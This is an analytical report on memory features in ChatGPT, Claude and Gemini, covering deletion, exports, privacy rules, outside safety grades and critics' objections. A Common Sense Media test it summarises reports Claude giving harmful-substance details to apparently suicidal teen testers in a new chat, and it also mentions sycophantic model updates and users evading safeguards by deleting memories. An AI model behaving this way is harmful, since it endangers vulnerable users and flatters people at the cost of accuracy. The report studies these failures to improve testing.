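ChatGPT can bring up a detail after a user deletes the saved memory of it, even if the delete button works. Suppose a user tells ChatGPT in March that she takes medication for anxiety, and ChatGPT saves a memory of it. In May she deletes the memory but leaves the conversation in her history. ChatGPT can still mention the medication in June, because chat-history memory can draw on the March conversation. If she deletes only the conversation, the saved memory remains.

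OpenAI currently tells users to delete both, then remove the information from the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. The nurse would have to find every conversation where she mentioned the medication. Turning memory off wouldn't be enough, because ChatGPT can learn the same facts from her old chats if she turns memory back on. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but leaves the source in place. This is close to the suppression Bogen described, except that OpenAI now explains it. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

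Sampson and Bogen argue that it is wrong to assume people can manage their data like this across many services. That seems right for ChatGPT, where removing one fact can take half a dozen steps.

Deleting information from Claude has become less convenient. Under the older design, Anthropic removed deleted conversations from the memory summary within 24 hours. Now a user who deletes a conversation has to delete the memories from it separately. If the user deletes only the memory, Claude can still find the conversation on paid plans when the user asks it to search past chats.

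Google says that deleting a Gemini chat also removes its activity record and anything created in it, such as documents. A tester would still need to check whether Gemini still uses information from the deleted chat. One way is to mention an invented allergy, delete the chat, and ask for a recipe some weeks later.

### Why Claude and Gemini have no comparable figures

Researchers could study ChatGPT because its exports recorded each saved memory inside the conversation that produced it. Claude's exports also include memory, according to Anthropic, but Zaman and Hoque reported that they didn't find a comparable feature. Portable AI Memory's *Anthropic / Claude*, a technical guide checked against a real export in February 2026, may explain the disagreement. The export's memories.json file held one block of text about the user and another for each project, so a researcher could look for health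 details but couldn't count separate memories or tell which message had led to each one.

Zaman and Hoque exported their own Gemini data and found no specific field for memory. They also believe that ChatGPT's exports no longer contain memory entries. If so, nobody can repeat the study of 2,050 memories in the same way on ChatGPT's newer system.

Researchers could still compare the three chatbots by having the same scripted conversations with each and reading what appears in the settings. This would show how each one treats the same remark, but not what it has stored about real users.

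### Anthropic's rules from August 2026

Anthropic's current rules are much easier to test than the older promises. By default, Claude doesn't store details about topics such as health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity. Users can turn on a setting that allows this, and Anthropic says that Claude then shows a notice each time it saves such a detail. Claude doesn't save sensitive details from before the change, and if the user turns the setting off, it removes the ones it has saved.

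Claude never stores government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks it to, and it is supposed to tell the user that it can't.

A tester can check each of these rules. With the setting off, the tester could mention a health condition in passing in 100 conversations and then read the topic files. If none of the conditions appeared, the true failure rate would probably be below about 3%. The tester could then ask Claude to remember an invented passport number. Claude should refuse and add no new entry.

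It is sometimes unclear whether a stored note breaks Anthropic's rules. Anthropic uses a gluten allergy as an example of something Claude remembers only with the setting on, so a note that the user has an allergy would break the rule with the setting off. A note that she likes gluten-free recipes might not, though it reveals almost as much. The phrase "other similar areas" at the end of Anthropic's list is even more open to interpretation. Anthropic says on its help page that it evaluates memory, and publishing the failure rate for cases like these would show how well the rules work.

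## Weighing the judgments of outside observers

Most outside observers graded a whole company or criticised a document, such as a model card, rather than assessing memory itself. A smaller group wrote about memory, and one organisation, Common Sense Media, tested a finished product with memory on and off. It's easy to confuse these judgments and treat a company's overall grade as evidence of whether its memory feature is safe.

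### Grades for whole companies

The broadest grades come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The table compares some of their grades with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), published seven months earlier.

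| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+, then C+ | C+, then C | C, then C |
| Risk assessment | B, then C+ | B, then C+ | C+, then C+ |
| Current harms | C+, then B- | C-, then C | C, then C |
| Information sharing | A-, then B+ | B, then B- | C, then B- |

The July grades are based on 37 indicators. None of the indicators' definitions mentions memory, and none covers whether a company repeats its safety tests when it adds a feature to a chatbot already in use. So OpenAI's drop from C+ to C doesn't reflect a finding about ChatGPT's memory, and Google's better grade for information sharing doesn't mean that Google disclosed more about Gemini's memory.

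A few indicators come close to covering memory. The experts' evidence on dangerous capabilities includes whether each company released the same version of the model that it tested. Anthropic and OpenAI did so for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, while Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of tests and described the changes. This check is useful, but it covers only the model, so a company could still pass if it tested a model with nothing in memory and released it to people with a year of stored notes.

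The privacy indicator asks whether a company trains its models on users' chats by default, which says little about how its memory feature behaves.

The reviewers also credited Anthropic as the only company to share both its system prompt and a description of how its models should behave. But if Claude was right when it told Willison that Anthropic adds unpublished instructions for memory, the shared prompt leaves out some of what Claude reads.

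Another indicator, new in July, covers serious incidents and how companies responded. A memory failure could count, but only after it had hurt someone or come close. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it can quickly restore an earlier model anywhere in the world, and gave the sycophantic update of 2025 as an example. Restoring a model doesn't by itself remove the notes that the faulty version wrote, because they are stored outside the model.

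The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information for the index, can't verify what companies report, and finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A low grade therefore can't show whether a company skipped a test or ran it and kept the results private.

The index's one finding that matters for memory is that OpenAI judged the risk of harm across sessions to be low after a study of beginners using an agent that had no memory. As of June 2026, OpenAI didn't appear to have published a newer randomised trial of this kind, as the index reports no mention of one in OpenAI's documents after the GPT-5 system card.

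The Future of Life Institute describes Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index as an empirical baseline for openness. The index's first two editions date from October 2023 and May 2024, before eleven of the thirteen memory releases of 2024 and 2025, so they offer little evidence of how companies disclosed those eleven.

### Verdicts on documents

Critics faulted Google for publishing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card late. Gemini's automatic memory launched on that model in August 2025, so the card is an obvious place to look for a memory test. But the criticism about timing is separate from whether the card covers memory, since Google could have published it on time and still left memory out.

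OpenAI's post-mortem on sycophancy got a warmer reception. Willison had called the company's first explanation "relatively thin", but he was delighted with the longer post-mortem, which reminded him of a good engineering report after an outage. He praised its account of how OpenAI trains and checks updates. The post-mortem gives no figures on memory, so his praise can't count as approval of OpenAI's disclosures about memory.

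### What critics of memory object to

Willison also wrote the most detailed complaint about ChatGPT's chat-history memory. *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) describes how he asked ChatGPT for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume. ChatGPT also added a "Half Moon Bay" sign, partly because he had mentioned being there in an earlier chat. He asked it to remove the sign and got the picture he wanted.

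His other example is more worrying for anyone who tests models. He gave o3 an ambiguous photograph of his neighbourhood to see whether it could work out the location, then realised that it could have learned his town from his chat history. He had to run the experiment again. If someone this experienced can leave memory on by accident, so can the people a company hires to attack its chatbot, which is a good reason for system cards to state whether memory was on during testing.

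Willison's general objection is that getting good answers from a language model depends on managing what it reads, and the new profile "removes that control completely". Before, he could delete unhelpful notes from the old list. When he asked ChatGPT how to opt out, it couldn't answer.

He was less alarmed after he got ChatGPT to print the profile. He had worried that one silly conversation might affect all later ones, but thought the model had "quite good taste" in what it kept. In September 2025 he was also reassured to learn that the record of recent chats left out ChatGPT's replies. He starts a new chat when the model gets stuck on a bug in his code, and he didn't want its bad ideas to carry over.

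He didn't discuss the risk that leaving out the chatbot's replies will preserve a user's mistake without the correction. Bensal and colleagues found this problem in other memory services.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, where Bogen tested deletion, worries more about incentives and oversight. Bogen, who worked on AI policy at Meta before leading the centre's AI Governance Lab, thinks personalised AI is repeating the worst part of social media's history. Her colleague Ruchika Joshi is more hopeful about users, arguing in *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough* that people can understand memory far more easily than training data or model weights, because they can look at what an assistant remembers and decide whether they mind. She adds that even a well-designed memory system can do harm without other safeguards and wider oversight.

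The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, starts from the benefits of personalisation. Its *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026) recommends letting users see when personalisation happens and manage or delete memories. It also warns policymakers against holding back technology that many people value. ITIF and Joshi agree on the controls and differ mainly on how much else is necessary. The experiments on sycophancy support Joshi's position, since a profile that is accurate, visible and welcome can still make the answers worse.

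The April 2026 review by Columbia's Tow Center summarises other people's research and misstates details of two of the studies. Its own contribution is an argument about financial incentives. CJR reports that OpenAI's advertising trial passed $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks, and cites a paper in *Science* in which people rated flattering answers as better and were more willing to use those models again. A company that earns more when people return has a reason to tolerate flattery, but this doesn't show that OpenAI decided to do so, and it withdrew its most flattering update within days.

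Some objections are about tact. Writing about ChatGPT's memory, Axios recalled how Facebook once showed a father an automatic "Year in Review" video with smiling pictures of his daughter, who had recently died of cancer. The video was factually accurate, and an equally painful reminder from a chatbot could count as a success on a test of factual recall.

### Common Sense Media's test of Claude

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) is different because its testers used the product. The US nonprofit, which reviews media for families, tested Claude on the website and the app from January to 25 February 2026, with memory on and off. The testers posed as users aged 13 to 17. Anthropic restricts Claude to adults but relies on people to give their real age.

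The tests used free and Pro accounts. Anthropic didn't give free users memory until 2 March, so the tests with memory on must have used the Pro accounts.

Within a single conversation, Claude did well. It remembered earlier signs of distress when a tester later asked something that looked innocent, and it kept directing testers to real help. But testers who had shown clear signs of suicidal thinking could open a new chat and immediately get details about harmful substances that Claude had just refused to give. With memory on, Claude remembered some things from one chat to the next, but it still had "holes in its memory related to safety topics".

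This is the best outside evidence about how a memory feature handled danger in one of the three chatbots. Common Sense Media illustrates the finding with a pair of screenshots but doesn't give a failure rate with it, or separate rates for memory on and off. So the evidence shows that the protection could disappear, but not how often.

The cause is also uncertain. At the time, Claude's memory summary updated every 24 hours, so if testers opened the new chat a few minutes after the old one, the summary couldn't yet have included the warning signs. Claude could also search past chats, but it had little reason to when asked about a substance. Or Anthropic may have designed the summary to leave out sensitive topics. Testers could have distinguished between these explanations by waiting two days and asking again, though the danger to someone in crisis that evening would have been the same in either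 case.

A second finding, according to the assessment's summary, is that teenagers can remove what Claude remembers about them, "resulting in less restricted responses". The fuller account describes the responses as only "potentially" less restricted, and it doesn't include answers from before and after a deletion. It's plausible that Claude would be less careful with a 15-year-old after she deleted her age, but the published account doesn't demonstrate it.

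When testers dodged questions about their age, Claude treated them as teenagers and adjusted its answers, but that caution didn't carry over to the next chat. Claude can, however, store a user's claim to be an adult in the profile, so a false claim could last longer than well-founded caution.

Common Sense Media rated Claude a moderate risk overall and praised how it handled attachment. When a tester called Claude a close friend, it explained why it couldn't be one and asked whether the tester had people who could fill that role. Mowshowitz had objected to instructions that encourage this kind of distance. The two were thinking of different users, and a reply that suits a lonely 14-year-old may well seem cold to an adult who was just being friendly.

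### When forgetting is the danger

In the tests, Claude failed to recall the one piece of information that should have changed its answer. Most critics of memory assume instead that problems come from remembering too much.

OpenAI's test results for its safety summaries imply that ChatGPT had the same problem, so this weakness isn't peculiar to Claude.

It also puts privacy and safety in conflict. Under Anthropic's rules of August 2026, Claude doesn't store health details unless the user allows it, and a remark about wanting to die is presumably a health detail. If Claude follows the rule, the nurse's remark in May wouldn't be in memory when she asks about sedatives in June, unless Anthropic handles warning signs some other way. The privacy rule is sensible for most people, but it could make the gap that testers found in February the default.

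A complete record would also have drawbacks, since Claude might bring up the nurse's worst month while helping with a spreadsheet. Keeping warning signs in a separate safety summary, as OpenAI does, seems better than relying on ordinary memory for both safety and everyday help, though users have less control over a summary meant to restrict what they can get.

An auditor can't assume that less memory is safer, so a test needs some cases where a stored detail should change the answer and others where it shouldn't. PersistBench did this for preferences and facts by including questions that a model couldn't answer well without memory. A safety version would replace some of those facts with signs of danger.

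### The developers' case for saying less

One reasonable answer the companies have to some of this criticism is that system cards describe models, while memory is part of the product. The law mostly follows the same distinction. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, statutes in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Redesigning memory without changing the model probably wouldn't trigger that requirement.

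But the companies already describe products in their cards. OpenAI listed memory among o3's tools and explained in the ChatGPT agent card why it had turned memory off. Its August 2026 card specifies which products use which version of a model. Under the European Union's voluntary code for AI developers, tests should match a model's "expected use context", which arguably includes memory when a chatbot has it on by default. A rule about what belongs in a system card also can't explain why most launch posts didn't report safety tests.

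Developers can also argue, with some justification, that features change too fast for formal reports. In April 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's memory three times in 15 days. But its six main memory releases of 2024 and 2025 were spread over almost 16 months, or about one every three months. A company could not run a long study of real users before each release, but it could rerun an automated comparison of a thousand answers. OpenAI did something similar when it measured the usefulness of three generations of memory on the same scale.

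Willison's experience suggests a better version of this argument. Memory adds what he called an "enormously complex set of extra conditions" to a model's behaviour. No company can test every profile or every question, but they all publish results from samples of questions and could sample profiles the same way. A few dozen profiles, from empty to extreme, would be a reasonable start.

A third reason for saying less is that detailed results could help attackers. OpenAI withheld its testers' prompt injections for this reason, but still published several failure rates in the same card. The argument barely applies to sycophancy, which doesn't involve an attacker.

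An independent reviewer could read results in private when they are too dangerous to publish. The Future of Life Institute thinks outside review matters most in areas such as biosecurity, where companies may cite such dangers as a reason to publish less. The institute assessed nine companies for its index and found no mention of any of them commissioning an independent review of their safety evaluations. From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, give the auditor unredacted versions of what they publish under the law, and post a redacted report. The auditor will check whether the company followed its safety framework, so the audit will cover memory only if the framework does.

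The companies' best argument is that user controls are a safeguard, and some of their record supports it. In May 2025 Willison asked for memory that stayed inside one project. OpenAI released that three months later, and he praised it. He also welcomed Claude's visible searches and editable summary. These changes address a real problem by letting people keep parts of their lives separate.

Memory controls work less well when people can't see what shaped an answer. When OpenAI added a list of sources under personalised answers, it admitted the list might be incomplete. VentureBeat warned that the list could conflict with businesses' own logs. Malcolm Harkins, chief trust and security officer at the security company HiddenLayer, told the site that the list was "directionally useful but insufficient on its own".

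Companies may also hide profiles because their contents upset users. Willison quotes Mikhail Parakhin on the early days of memory in Microsoft's Bing. The team had planned to let users see and edit their profiles, but people reacted badly to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", so the team hid the profiles. A hidden guess about a user can still influence answers, and nobody is likely to correct it if it's wrong.

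Common Sense Media's assessment complicates both sides of this argument. Willison wants to be able to edit what a chatbot stores about him, which is reasonable for an adult doing research, but the same ability could let a teenager remove the information that makes Claude careful. A company could reduce this conflict by storing signs of danger or age separately from preferences, as OpenAI does with its safety summaries. It would then need to test both stores and tell users that the safety store exists.

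### Where independent testers haven't looked

Outside organisations test models before release. For GPT-5.5, they included Apollo Research, SecureBio and the British and American government institutes, and they examined deception, biology and hacking. The UK institute also tested Claude Opus 4.7, and Google used outside testers for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Future of Life Institute lists what each group examined, and none of the lists includes memory. The most access OpenAI and Google reported giving was through an API with safety measures removed, so these testers probably never saw a profile filled with a user's stored memories.

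CJR noted another gap in April 2026: no study had directly tested how personalisation changes the news and sources that a chatbot presents. Any such changes could affect many people. The review mentions a study in which all twenty people interviewed preferred AI to going directly to news publishers, partly because they thought it was less biased. If a profile makes the chatbot lean towards its user's politics, those people would be among the least likely to notice.

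Gemini has had the least scrutiny. Outside the work on planted memories, none of these critics reports a memory test that names Gemini. Testers could easily apply Common Sense Media's method to it. They could mention a crisis in one chat, then ask a risky question in a new chat a few minutes later and again after several days, both with past-chat memory on and with it off.

Emotional dependence would be harder to study. Common Sense Media's testers used invented accounts for about two months, long enough to see how Claude responds when someone calls it a friend. Their tests couldn't show how a real person is affected by talking every night for a year to a chatbot that remembers more and more about them.
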